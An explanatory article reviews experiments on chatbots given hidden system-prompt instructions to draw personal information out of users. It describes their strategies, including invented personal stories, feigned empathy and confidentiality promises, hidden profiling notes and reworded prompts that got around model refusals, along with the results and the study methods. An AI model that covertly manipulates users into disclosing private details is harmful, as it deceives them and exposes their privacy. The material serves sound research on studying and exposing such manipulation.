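# Experiments on chatbots instructed to draw personal information out of users

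## What does it mean to instruct a chatbot to draw out personal information?

A chatbot is a program that converses in text using a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of writing to produce a likely continuation of the text it receives. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini are familiar general-purpose chatbots, and many smaller ones (tutors, shopping assistants, companions) run on the same kinds of model. Whoever sets up a chatbot can give the model instructions before the conversation begins, which users normally never see. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether chatbots instructed to collect personal information get more of it from users than ordinary chatbots do. Personal information means any fact about an identifiable person, from age or hobbies to health, income or passwords. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested this with 502 people in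 *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. Other researchers have used smaller groups of people, or language models that play the part of users.

### A goal that the user cannot see

The instructions that come before the conversation make up the system prompt. Every time the user sends a message, the software combines the system prompt, the conversation so far, and the new message into one text. The model continues that text, and the user sees only the continuation. The model therefore receives the instructions for every reply, but the user never sees them. In the persuasion experiment that *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes, the researchers kept their instructions on their own server, which passed each participant's message to an OpenAI model and sent back the reply. Participants would not have found the instructions even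 in the survey page's source code.

Most system prompts contain routine instructions, such as what persona to adopt, which subjects to avoid, or how to format an answer. Even so, *Prompt Governance?* (2026) reports that most providers of the underlying models keep their system prompts confidential, and that many models are instructed to refuse when a user asks to see them. Some companies publish theirs, sometimes after public pressure, as *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes, and some jurisdictions have begun to require or encourage publication in particular settings.

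OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* promises that the company will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT. But other people can build chatbots on the same models with little technical skill, and Zhan and colleagues put the number in OpenAI's store for customized chatbots alone at more than three million. However, every model in the 502-person trial declined when the researchers told it directly to ask users for personal information, and the researchers had to find other wording to make the models comply.

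Suppose a woman tells a careers chatbot that she has worked in hospital payroll for nine years, since her A-levels and a year of travelling, and wants to retrain as a physiotherapist. The chatbot describes two ways into the profession. It then asks what she earns now, as any decent adviser would, because one of them would leave her without a salary for a long time. She answers, and it gives her a sensible rough budget. Then it asks, in the same helpful tone, which bank she uses. The chatbot doesn't need to know this to advise her on retraining, but the conversation has already turned to money, and she may well answer.

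If the system prompt told the model to collect financial details, both questions served that goal, and the relevant one was probably less likely to put her off. She can't tell from the salary question whether the model was given that instruction, since an ordinary chatbot might have asked it too. The two chatbots differ in their system prompts, and a reader of the conversation can't reliably infer that difference from any single question.

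### Volunteered, elicited and inferred information

The woman volunteered her job and her nine years in it. The chatbot elicited her salary and her bank by asking for them. A model could also infer things she never stated. Pupils usually sit A-levels at 18, so after a year of travelling and nine in payroll she would be about 28, and her mention of A-levels makes it likely that she went to school in Britain. In the experiments, disclosure means that a user states personal information in the conversation, so it includes her job, salary and bank but not her age.

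Experiments with hidden instructions are about elicited information. Where a language model plays the user, researchers have also tested what a chatbot can infer.

Inference needs separate treatment because a chatbot can infer personal information without asking any questions. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed every message in which a classifier found an explicit statement about age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They had Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta, guess the country, gender and age bracket of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's guesses for a group that are right with the share of the group's members it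 finds. The average score, weighted by group size, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the most common group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

Some users' countries were easy for the model to infer, since Brazilians could be identified by their Portuguese. But it mistook about half of the women for men, often because they asked technical questions, and placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. A person can lie when a chatbot asks for information, but a model that infers it may rely on a stereotype, and the person never gets the chance to correct the mistake.

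In real conversations, volunteering information is harder to distinguish from answering a question than the payroll example suggests. Zhiping Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, read 200 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared through a browser extension in the winter of 2022–23. Some users gradually revealed more about themselves, sometimes in response to ChatGPT's requests. One user had asked ChatGPT to act as a therapist and responded to its advice with increasingly specific details. This looks a lot like elicitation, but the chatbot was ordinary and the user had chosen its role.

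### What people tell ordinary chatbots

People tell ordinary chatbots a good deal about themselves without any hidden instruction, though estimates of how much depend heavily on how researchers count. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to measure this, studied WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who got free use of OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they wrote. Software found identifiers, mostly names of people and organizations, in over 70% of the queries examined. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic that such software does not look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use. The 70% figure is a poor guide to how much people reveal about themselves, because the software also flagged names in stories, and stories were one of the most common requests.

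More recent collections come from people who exported and donated their entire ChatGPT histories, so they wrote most of their messages without researchers in mind. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, found personal information in 35% of the conversations of 300 users in the United States and Europe. Early in their data, 60 to 70% of participants disclosed something, and that share rose above 90% after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. A language model labelled the conversations and agreed with human coders on personal information 79% of the time. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from the four countries they studied. A quarter of those messages concerned jobs and education, and fewer than 2% contained account credentials. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports explicit personal health information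 in about 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations.

*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower figure, 8% of 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. Differences in method help explain the gap. The study used conversations for which users had created a public link, and people are presumably less willing to share their most personal exchanges that way. It also left out religion and political opinion, and counted only disclosures that posed a privacy risk, while Karnam's team counted views and feelings as well.

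Surveys also show what people believe they share with chatbots, or would share. Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025), in *'AI is from the devil.'*, surveyed 422 people and found that chatbot users rarely share identifiers or account credentials but often share facts about their lifestyle, health, standard of living and opinions. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, asked 211 British users how willing they would be to share different kinds of information if it were relevant to their task. Of these users, 93% were not at all willing to give banking details, compared with 21% for health and medical history and 6% for personality and interests.

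Americans seem warier about sharing health information, although they were asked a different question. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) asked 267 US users which facts they would hesitate to share. Of these users, 95% picked credit card numbers, 70% medical information, 29% income and 11% education. The sample was young, highly educated and recruited through social media and acquaintances, so the order of the items is more reliable than the exact percentages.

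In the British survey, Malki and colleagues described a chatbot with a hidden goal of manipulating a user into sharing banking details. About 64% of respondents thought this was possible, but only 21% had considered it before.

### The ideas behind the strategies

Seven in ten of the Americans hesitate to share medical information, while health details appear in about a fifth of the conversations in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*. These are different people in different countries, so the two numbers do not show that anyone acted against their stated views. But researchers have often found a gap elsewhere between the concern people express about privacy and what they do to protect it, which they call the privacy paradox. The British respondents had taken an average of 1.4 of the eight protective steps that the survey listed, such as deleting old chats or removing sensitive details from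 a message, and only 7% had opted out of having their conversations used to train models.

A common explanation for why people disclose personal information is the privacy calculus, the idea that they weigh privacy against benefit. On this account, the woman who wants to be a physiotherapist gives her salary because she values a useful budget more than keeping that figure private. Several of the 19 chatbot users whom Zhiping Zhang and colleagues interviewed described such a trade-off, and one called it a "fair game". But people need some idea of the risks to weigh them. Most of the interviewees did not know that they could keep their conversations out of training, and several misunderstood how the chatbot produced its answers. Malki and colleagues object to the calculus for a different reason. They argue that some people do nothing to protect their privacy because they distrust the companies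 and see no control worth using, and that observers then mistake their resignation for a preference for convenience.

Someone designing a chatbot to collect information hardly needs to know which explanation is right, as long as giving people something first makes them more willing to answer. Zhan and colleagues based one of their strategies on this idea. They instructed their user-benefit chatbot to address the user's request and then ask for personal information in each turn.

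Another strategy relied on what psychologists call the norm of reciprocity in self-disclosure. When one person confides something, the listener tends to feel they should share something equally personal in return. A chatbot has no personal life of its own to talk about, so the reciprocal chatbot in the 502-person trial told short, relatable stories about other people. It also offered empathy, validated the user's feelings, avoided judgement and gave assurances of confidentiality. The researchers thought users would be less aware that their personal information was being collected if it felt like part of a social exchange.

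These instructions go well beyond reciprocity in the strict sense. A promise of confidentiality, for instance, might lead people to disclose more without making them feel indebted. If people disclose more to such a chatbot, the result alone can't show which feature was responsible. Later experiments have tried to separate the effects by varying one feature at a time.

### Why the experiments need a comparison group and random assignment

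People include personal information in about a third of their ordinary conversations, so a chatbot with hidden instructions to draw it out would collect plenty even if the instructions had no effect. To measure the effect of the instructions, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who talk to a chatbot without those instructions.

Existing conversations can't easily show whether a chatbot's questions draw out personal information. Karnam and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT increasingly ends its replies with a question or a suggestion. Users disclosed personal information in about 60% of the conversations in which they took up at least one of these, and in about 40% of those in which they ignored them all. The follow-up questions may have drawn the information out, but a longer conversation offers both more suggestions to take up and more occasions to mention one's health or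 family, so the two would go together even if the questions had no effect. The subject also matters, because someone who wants to talk about depression will disclose more to almost any chatbot. When users treated ChatGPT as a companion, more than 35% of turns contained personal information, compared with 18 to 20% when they treated it as an adviser or assistant, and nearly a quarter of the companion conversations were about mental health.

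Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide which chatbot each person talks to. Talkative people, cautious people and people with something on their minds then end up in every group in roughly equal numbers. Some chance differences remain, but they shrink as the groups grow, and statistical tests can estimate how large a gap in disclosure chance alone would produce. If the people who talked to the instructed chatbot disclosed more than the others by a wider margin than that, the instruction is the best explanation. Zhan and colleagues also let each participant talk to only one chatbot. Someone who has just faced a string of personal questions may be on guard in a second conversation, or may have got used to answering.

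The meaning of the gap depends on which chatbots are compared. The 502-person trial included a benign chatbot, which had no instruction to collect personal information, and a direct chatbot, which had instructions only to ask for it openly. If the reciprocal chatbot obtains more information than the benign one, some of the difference may come simply from asking, because people who face more questions give more answers. Only the comparison with the direct chatbot can show what the empathy and the stories add. In a study where even the comparison chatbot has a hidden goal, researchers can measure the effect of a strategy but not the effect of the goal itself.

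## What did experiments with simulated users show?

The first experiment of this kind, in *Beyond Memorization* by Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), used simulated users. The researchers mostly tested whether nine language models could infer 520 people's age, sex, city and other personal details from their existing Reddit comments. In a shorter part of the paper, they tested whether a chatbot could steer a conversation to get the clues it needed. They thought that testing this on real people would raise serious ethical concerns, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4 play both the chatbot and the users. Zhan and colleagues, and Shuning Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Power of Words*, have since tested such chatbots on real people.

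### A public task and a hidden one

Staab and colleagues write the system prompt as S = (Tₚ, Tₕ), where Tₚ is a public task and Tₕ a hidden one. In round i of the conversation, the user sends a message mᵢ and the model replies with a public response, rᵢᵖ. The model also writes notes on the user in a hidden response, rᵢʰ, which only the chatbot's operator can read. The attack succeeds if the chatbot completes Tₕ without the user ever becoming aware of it.

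In the experiment, the chatbot's public task was to be an engaging conversational partner, like the characters on the chatbot service Character.AI, while its hidden task was to find out where the user lived, their age and their sex. In each round, the notes recorded what the chatbot had learned so far and what its next message was meant to draw out.

In one published conversation, the simulated user is a 61-year-old retired man in Auckland, New Zealand. He opens by grumbling about the weeds in his garden and asks for tips. The chatbot writes in its notes that his English could be British, Australian or from New Zealand. It replies that watering the ground first loosens the roots, and adds that this is worth trying if it's warm where he is. According to the notes, it brings up the weather because he might mention the season, which would point to a hemisphere. He answers that it is a chilly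 winter "down here", and the chatbot drops Britain from its list.

The chatbot then mentions hiking with its dog in California and asks about trails near the user. The user names the Waitakere Ranges, which are in New Zealand, and a round later recommends the Auckland War Memorial Museum. The chatbot made up the dog, as well as a grandfather with war stories, to prompt the user to share similar details. After eight messages from the user, it correctly guesses that he is a man living in Auckland, without having asked him directly for either fact.

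The chatbot first guessed that he was 35, with 40 and 45 as alternatives, partly because he had mentioned hearing from his father about the protests against the Springbok rugby tour. This was a fair conclusion, but the memory did not fit the simulated user's profile. He was 61 in 2023, so he would have been about 19 during the 1981 tour and would probably have remembered the protests himself.

### How often the chatbot guessed right

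Staab and colleagues used 20 profiles, each with an age, sex, city, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. For each simulated user, GPT-4 received one profile and some examples drawn from the real Reddit comments in which human readers had found personal details hardest to work out. The researchers told the simulated users not to state their location, age or sex in an obvious way, but to be specific, include personal details and let the profile show strongly in what they wrote. Simulated users with these instructions will rarely name the city they live in, but will repeatedly hint at it.

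The chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time across 224 conversations. The table compares the results with rough estimates of what someone could score without reading the conversation, and with GPT-4's results on the real Reddit comments.

| Fact | Right in simulated conversations | Right by guessing alone (estimate) | Right on real Reddit comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | 60.3% | 5%, if all 20 profiles had different cities | 86.2% |
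| Age | 49.6% | 24%, if ages ran evenly from 20 to 65 | 78.3% |
| Sex | 67.9% | 50%, if half the profiles were women | 97.8% |

The estimate for age assumes that a guess within five years counts as right, the rule Staab and colleagues used for the Reddit comments.

Location is by far the most impressive result, since there are thousands of cities to choose from. The result for sex is much weaker than it looks. With 20 profiles and 224 conversations, each profile appeared about 11 times, and the chatbot may well have made the same mistake about the same profile again and again. In that case the evidence is closer to 20 cases than to 224, and getting 68% of 20 cases right is not far from what coin tosses could produce. The reasoning in the published conversations does not inspire much confidence either. The chatbot decided that one user was probably male partly because he shovelled snow. (He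 was.)

Staab and colleagues describe these accuracies as similar to GPT-4's on the Reddit comments, and take this as a sign that their simulated users resembled real ones. This seems generous, since all three figures are 26 to 30 points lower. The closest figure is the 69% that GPT-4 scored on the details human readers had found hardest to infer, and the simulated users were modelled on comments of that kind. Even a perfect match would not show that the simulation was realistic, because the Reddit users were not replying to a chatbot that was trying to learn about them.

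### What a simulated user leaves out

The experiment measured inference much more than disclosure. Staab and colleagues scored the chatbot's guesses but did not count what the users stated, and the users were instructed not to state the three facts openly. The researchers also did not test a chatbot with only the public task, so the 59.2% figure can't show how much the hidden task added. The simulated users were so strongly instructed to write in character that they might have mentioned the weeds and the museum to an ordinary chatbot too.

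Researchers who only want to study what can be inferred about users from their chats can use real ChatGPT histories instead of simulated users, as Zaman and Garimella did. But the people in those histories were talking to an ordinary chatbot, so their chats don't show how users would respond to one that steered them toward revealing personal information.

A real person who came to talk about weeds might wonder why the chatbot keeps asking about his local museums. He could change the subject, refuse to answer, make something up or close the window. A language model playing a user has no privacy to lose, and it keeps replying for as long as the program runs. It can write that it feels uneasy, and it can lie, but how often it does either depends on its training and instructions. Experimenters therefore can't learn how often people refuse from simulated users whose willingness to answer comes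 from the experimenters' own instructions.

GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so its accuracy is no guide to what current models could infer. The experiment matters mainly because it showed that a widely available model, with no special training, could keep up a friendly conversation while building a profile of the other party. Staab and colleagues also adapted the method, reducing it to one question and one answer, to produce 525 synthetic examples, which they released in place of the real Reddit comments. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) then used nearly identical instructions to simulate Reddit authors, who again had to be subtle about where they lived.

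### Later simulations

In later simulations, chatbots sought information that could do more damage if disclosed than age, sex and city. In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) simulated social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access. One model posed as a recruiter, a funding agency or a journalist on a professional network like LinkedIn. It tried to get identifying details, financial information or intellectual property from a second model, which played the victim. Each victim's personality was based on one of the "Big Five" traits used in psychology, such as agreeableness or conscientiousness. The researchers generated 900 conversations with a malicious goal and 450 without one, each ten turns long.

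Two people and a language model rated how far each malicious attempt had succeeded, and they agreed closely. An attempt that won the victim's trust counted as partly successful even if it didn't obtain the information. Attempts succeeded more often against highly agreeable victims. They also succeeded more often against highly conscientious ones, especially when the attacker posed as a funding agency.

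Kumarage and colleagues argue that the simulation is realistic because these patterns match earlier research on people. But I would expect agreeable victims to be trusting in any such simulation, because the model was given a description of an agreeable person and followed it.

The finding on conscientiousness is also a poor test of realism. Kumarage and colleagues cite studies in which people low in conscientiousness were more vulnerable to phishing, then explain their opposite result with studies in which conscientious people comply more readily with authority. If earlier research can support either result, agreement with it is weak evidence that the simulated victims behaved like people.

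*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) used a much larger set of 18,648 dialogues between a simulated scammer and a simulated victim, covering ten kinds of fraud. Its labels include one for dialogues in which the victim detects the scam and another for those that end without a resolution. The simulated victim can at least resist, although a model's output still determines when that happens.

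*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) comes closer to measuring disclosure. Each simulated user had a profile of ten facts, such as name, age and email address, and a fact counted as disclosed only if it appeared in something the user wrote. The paper treats its results as an upper bound because the protocol assumes that users answer the follow-up questions, and the simulation can't show how much less real people would disclose.

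### Do simulated users disclose as people do?

Several studies from 2026 compare simulated users with real ones, but none of those described here involves a chatbot with hidden instructions to collect personal information. The closest to a live conversation is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks, with the same chatbot as the agent.

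The chatbot completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and only 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. Simulated users tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, while people tended to give a little and wait for the next question. One small model, trained specifically to imitate users, included 4.8 such identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

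If simulated users are as forthcoming with a chatbot instructed to collect personal information as they were in this study, simulations will overstate how much it can collect. It is plausible that they would be, but the study doesn't establish it. Customers have to identify themselves to get help, and the human participants were also playing a role, so the details they gave away were not their own. Zhou and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to open-ended social conversation.

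Other evidence suggests that simulated users can also be too guarded. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could reproduce the results of 15 earlier studies of people. One of those studies had found that people disclose more when a website shows a link to its privacy policy. When the simulated participants had a description of their general attitude to privacy, virtually all gave false information whether or not the link was there. When the description was tailored to the situation, all 100 gave false information without the link, but only 21 did with it. The results from the tailored description match the human finding well, but a researcher who didn't already know that finding would have had no way to choose between the two descriptions.

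Across all tests, the models averaged between 50 and 64 on a scale from 0 to 100, and larger or newer models did not reliably score higher. Tests of behaviour had the lowest average, 56, but this is hard to interpret because scores on the behaviour scale rise with the size of an effect, not its accuracy. If 70% of people disclosed something in one condition and 50% in another, a simulation that matched those figures exactly would score only about 54. The privacy-link test is more informative than the averages because it shows how much changing the description can affect the result.

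Predicting individuals is harder still. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine models could predict 1,000 real people's survey answers about sharing data. Some of these people came from the survey by Zufferey and colleagues. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time when given the person's privacy attitudes and experience with AI, and 36.3% of the time when given nothing about them. Random guessing would score 20% on the five-point scale that most of the surveys used. The models seem to predict the average person's answers reasonably well, but to improve little when given information about a particular person. They did worst on people with a lot of AI experience, perhaps because they overestimated how freely such people share data.

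These were questionnaire answers, which may differ from what people type when a chatbot asks. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes a more direct comparison, checking whether simulated users mention their age, health, relationships, plans and beliefs in conversation as real chatbot users do.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of the same tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For chatbots with hidden instructions, researchers would test the same strategies on simulated users and on people, then compare the rankings. If the rankings match, simulated users could help researchers decide which strategies to test on people, even if the simulated users disclose more or less than people would.

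## How much more did people tell chatbots instructed to ask?

In their trial with 502 participants, Zhan and colleagues measured disclosure by real people instead of simulated users. They predicted that instructed chatbots would collect more personal information than a benign one, that the user-benefit chatbot would collect the most, and that a large model would collect more than a small one. The instructed chatbots did collect far more, but the user-benefit chatbot collected no more than one that simply asked, and the evidence about model size is limited.

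### Twelve chatbots, one conversation per person

The researchers wrote four system prompts (benign, direct, user-benefit and reciprocal) and ran each on three models, making 12 chatbots. The models were Mistral 7B and two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and how many it has is a rough measure of its size. All three models refused plain requests to collect personal information, but the researchers got around the refusals.

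Anyone can download these models, so the researchers could run them on their university's computers without any outside company receiving what participants disclosed. Before choosing them, the researchers gave several models the same invented user messages and compared the replies with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Llama and Mistral replies were similar, but Google's Gemma often failed to follow its instructions, so they left it out.

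Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They were adults proficient in English who had used a chatbot before and completed at least 500 earlier tasks with an approval rate of 98% or more. A third lived in Britain, a quarter elsewhere in Europe and just under a quarter in the United States. Each received $4 for about 20 minutes.

The researchers calculated they needed at least 39 people per chatbot to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the groups. They recruited more to allow for careless participants. Of the 600 people who finished, they removed 60 who failed an attention check, 30 who hardly interacted with their chatbot, and 8 who gave the same answer throughout the questionnaire. That left 502 people, 40 to 45 per chatbot.

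Removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable if one chatbot loses a different kind of person from another. Here the losses were probably too even to matter much. If each chatbot started with about 50 people, each lost between 5 and 10. People who quit before the end are a bigger concern, because the 600 include only those who finished. In the pilot studies, some participants left after several rounds of chatting, and the researchers added pop-up reminders to bring them back to the questionnaire. If the more intrusive chatbots drove away more of the reluctant people, those who stayed would be unusually willing to answer, and the trial would somewhat overstate how much personal information such chatbots collect.

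### Hiding the purpose until afterwards

The information sheet told participants only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot. They then opened a chat page, which offered example messages but encouraged them to talk about whatever they liked. After the conversation, they filled in a questionnaire about privacy, trust and their own honesty. They learned the full purpose of the study only after the questionnaire, and they could withdraw themselves and their data without penalty.

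This is called an incomplete-disclosure protocol. Zhan and colleagues describe it as a very mild form of deception and argue that they needed it, because people who know a study is about disclosure will watch what they disclose. The 84-person study in *Power of Words* used the same protocol. Its participants believed the researchers wanted to understand their general experiences with chatbots, and they could have their data deleted afterwards.

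The protocol hides a study's purpose from participants, but they still know they are in a study. Participants in the 502-person trial entered their Prolific ID before chatting, so they knew that researchers were running the chatbot.

The final questionnaire also measured general attitudes to privacy and security, and how strongly people felt obliged to return favours. None of these differed significantly between the groups, as expected after random assignment.

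### What the researchers counted

The researchers counted disclosures in the 502 conversations with a language model rather than by hand. The model, NuExtract, is trained to find specified kinds of facts in a text and put them into a structured list. The researchers gave it 103 categories drawn from American and European privacy rules and earlier research on sensitive information, including names, national identity numbers and credit card numbers. Each participant's score was the total number of items that NuExtract found in the conversation.

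To check the software, one of the researchers coded 60 conversations by hand, five for each chatbot. These contained 1,612 turns, or about 27 per conversation. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. NuExtract scored 0.818 against the human coder, which is high. Presidio, an older Microsoft tool for finding personal information, scored only 0.32.

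Zhan and colleagues point out that they used the counts to compare chatbots, so the absolute numbers matter less. This is a fair defence if errors affect every chatbot equally, since the ranking would stay the same if NuExtract missed one item in ten everywhere. But NuExtract could distort the comparison if it missed more in some kinds of conversation than in others, and a single kappa for all 60 conversations can't rule that out.

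There is some reason to worry about this, because the chatbots drew out different kinds of answers. One participant asked a reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice, and the chatbot asked how the couple had met. The participant replied that they had met at 16 and been friends for a while, that they would marry in August and honeymoon at the beach with the whole family, and that the participant's mother was still against it. Much of that reply probably fits none of the standard categories. Someone who gives a direct chatbot their age, sex, country and job in one short line has disclosed four items but has arguably revealed less than this participant did.

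A raw count also gives a favourite hobby the same weight as an income, and a made-up name the same weight as a real one. It doesn't separate what people volunteered from what the chatbot elicited. And it isn't adjusted for the length of the conversation, so a chatbot that people enjoyed talking to could collect more simply because they stayed longer.

A count also can't show how much the items reveal in combination. The researchers had planned to publish the conversations with personal details removed, and participants had consented. They changed their minds when they found that a sequence of degrees, jobs and dates could still identify someone without a name. They released their analysis scripts and questionnaires instead. This was responsible, but it means outside researchers can't do their own count of the disclosures by sensitivity or depth.

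### Direct questions collected more than empathy

Most conversations with the benign chatbot contained close to zero items of personal information, with a few exceptions. All three instructed chatbots collected significantly more. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected similar amounts, and both collected significantly more than the reciprocal chatbot.

The counts did not follow the bell-shaped distribution that the usual comparison of averages assumes, so the researchers used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the conversations by number of items and compares the groups' average ranks. The test statistic across the four sets of instructions was 218.96. Dividing it by 501, one less than the number of participants, shows that the instructions account for about 44% of the variation in ranks. That is a very large effect for a few paragraphs of hidden text, given how much people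 differ in what they talk about and how much they like to say. In follow-up comparisons between pairs of groups, every difference except the one between direct and user-benefit had a p-value below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than once in a thousand times.

Ranks show that the difference is large and reliable, but not how many more items people disclosed. The paper charts the counts but does not state the group averages in its text.

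The near-zero result for the benign chatbot is compatible with people telling ordinary chatbots a lot about themselves. In the ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues studied, only about a third of conversations contained any personal information. A short chat on a freely chosen topic, with a chatbot that rarely asks about the user, could easily contain none.

Most of the gap between the benign chatbot and the others probably comes from asking for personal information. The researchers coded the benign chatbot as rarely asking for it in 85% of conversations, while the instructed chatbots asked far more often. The direct chatbot had no strategy for winning people over, yet it collected as much as any other.

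The user-benefit chatbot was supposed to do better because it helped people before asking for personal information. The direct chatbots did the same in 54% of their conversations, although nobody had told them to, evidently because developers train these models to be helpful. The two kinds of chatbot therefore behaved much alike, which makes the trial a weak test of whether people disclose more to a chatbot that has just helped them. A proper test would need a direct chatbot that reliably withheld its help until the user had answered.

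The reciprocal chatbot's lower count is harder to explain. The coding showed no significant difference in how often the three instructed chatbots asked, so the kind of question may matter more. When one participant told a user-benefit chatbot about feeling awkward with colleagues and wanting to change jobs, the chatbot asked what had happened with the colleagues, and then for the participant's name and age. Reciprocal chatbots tended to ask questions that followed from what the person had just said, like the one about how the couple had met. Answering a request for a name and age produces two items, while answering a question about a relationship may produce a long story with few items that the software would count.

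If this explanation is right, the reciprocal chatbot's deficit comes partly from how disclosure was measured. People may also really have told it less. The researchers could test this by having people who don't know which chatbot was involved read a sample of conversations and judge how much each revealed about the participant.

### How reciprocity came to be called the most effective strategy

The reciprocal chatbot, which used strategies based on the social side of privacy, collected the least personal information of the three instructed chatbots. The abstract gives a different impression, because Zhan and colleagues describe such strategies there as "the most effective while minimizing perceived risks". When they discuss the trial's limitations later in the paper, they write that reciprocal chatbots elicit "less but more truthful data".

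The two statements are compatible if "effective" means collecting a lot of information without alarming anyone. Participants rated the reciprocal chatbot as less of a privacy risk than the direct and user-benefit chatbots, and they were less likely to report giving it false information. Someone who wants to collect information unnoticed might prefer it for those reasons. But the researchers did not combine quantity, truth and perceived risk into one score. Calling reciprocity the most effective strategy therefore depends on how much weight each of these gets, and a collector who mainly wanted as many items as possible would judge differently.

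The qualification weakened as the finding spread. The slides for the conference talk, *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI (CAI) Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), have the heading "Reciprocal CAI is the most effective", followed by quotations from satisfied participants. (CAI is the researchers' term for a chatbot.) Desmarais wrote in a Euronews article, *‘Malicious’ AI chatbots want to trick people into revealing private information* (2025), that chatbots using empathy or emotional support "extracted the most information", but the counts show the opposite among the instructed chatbots.

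According to the paper's appendix, the researchers chose the user-benefit and reciprocal chatbots running on Llama 3 70B for a later comparison because these two had been the most successful at eliciting disclosures. If "successful" refers to the counts, the reciprocal chatbot must have collected more than the direct one on this model, the largest of the three, even though it collected less across all three together. That could happen if empathy and relevant follow-up questions require a more capable model than blunt questions do. But "successful" may have the same broad sense here as "effective" does in the abstract, and the main comparison can't settle the matter because it pools the three models. The question is worth settling because current models are far more capable than Llama 3 70B, and the strategies might rank differently on them.

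### The figure of 12.5 times

King's College London's press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), says near the top that a malicious chatbot can get people to disclose "up to 12.5 times more" about themselves. It does not explain how the figure was calculated. The figure does not appear in the text of the preprint or in the slides that Zhan and colleagues presented. HASP Lab's *Malicious LLMs deceive people*, a summary on the website of the researchers' own group, also omits it and reports only that people shared significantly more.

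The obvious source would be a ratio, the average or median count for an instructed chatbot divided by the count for the benign one. Such a ratio is unreliable when the benign chatbot collects almost nothing. It would be 12.5 if people gave the benign chatbot one item on average and an instructed chatbot 12.5, but also if the averages were 0.2 and 2.5. Twelve or 13 items would give the chatbot's operator a fairly detailed profile, while two or three might be an age, a country and a hobby.

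Small changes in the lower number also change the ratio a lot. If the benign average were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ratio would fall from 12.5 to about 6, even though the instructed chatbot collected just as much. "Up to" also suggests that 12.5 was the largest of several ratios, perhaps for the best of the nine instructed chatbots, so the typical ratio would be lower.

The number may still be a correct calculation from data that the researchers have but did not publish. But without the calculation nobody can tell what it measures, and it is a poor summary of the trial. The trial does give good evidence that the instructions made a large difference to how many items people disclosed.

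### Which facts people disclosed

People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. The order was much the same across the chatbots, so the instructions seem to have changed how much people disclosed more than which kinds of facts. People also disclosed health conditions, income and other more sensitive facts, but less often.

Zhan and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the smaller number of sensitive facts: people were more careful with them, or the chatbots asked for them less. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations from the counts alone. They would also need to know how often the chatbots asked for each kind of fact and how often people answered. If a chatbot asked 100 people for their age and 10 for their income, and everyone replied, age would be ten times as common in the data even though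 nobody had been more careful about income.

The chatbots' goal was also untargeted elicitation, meaning that any personal information counted, including easy facts such as someone's age and hobbies. The results therefore can't show how well a chatbot would do if it needed one particular fact that people prefer to keep to themselves.

Common facts can be harmful when a chatbot collects several from one person, because fewer other people fit the description with each added fact. Many people are 34, many live in Leeds and many work as veterinary nurses, but very few people match all three. The 30 most frequently disclosed categories also included city, education, marital status, religion and number of children.

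### Did the larger model collect more?

Chatbots running on Llama 3 70B collected significantly more personal information than those on either smaller model. The two smaller models did not differ significantly. Zhan and colleagues conclude that larger models seem to extract more, which partly supports their prediction.

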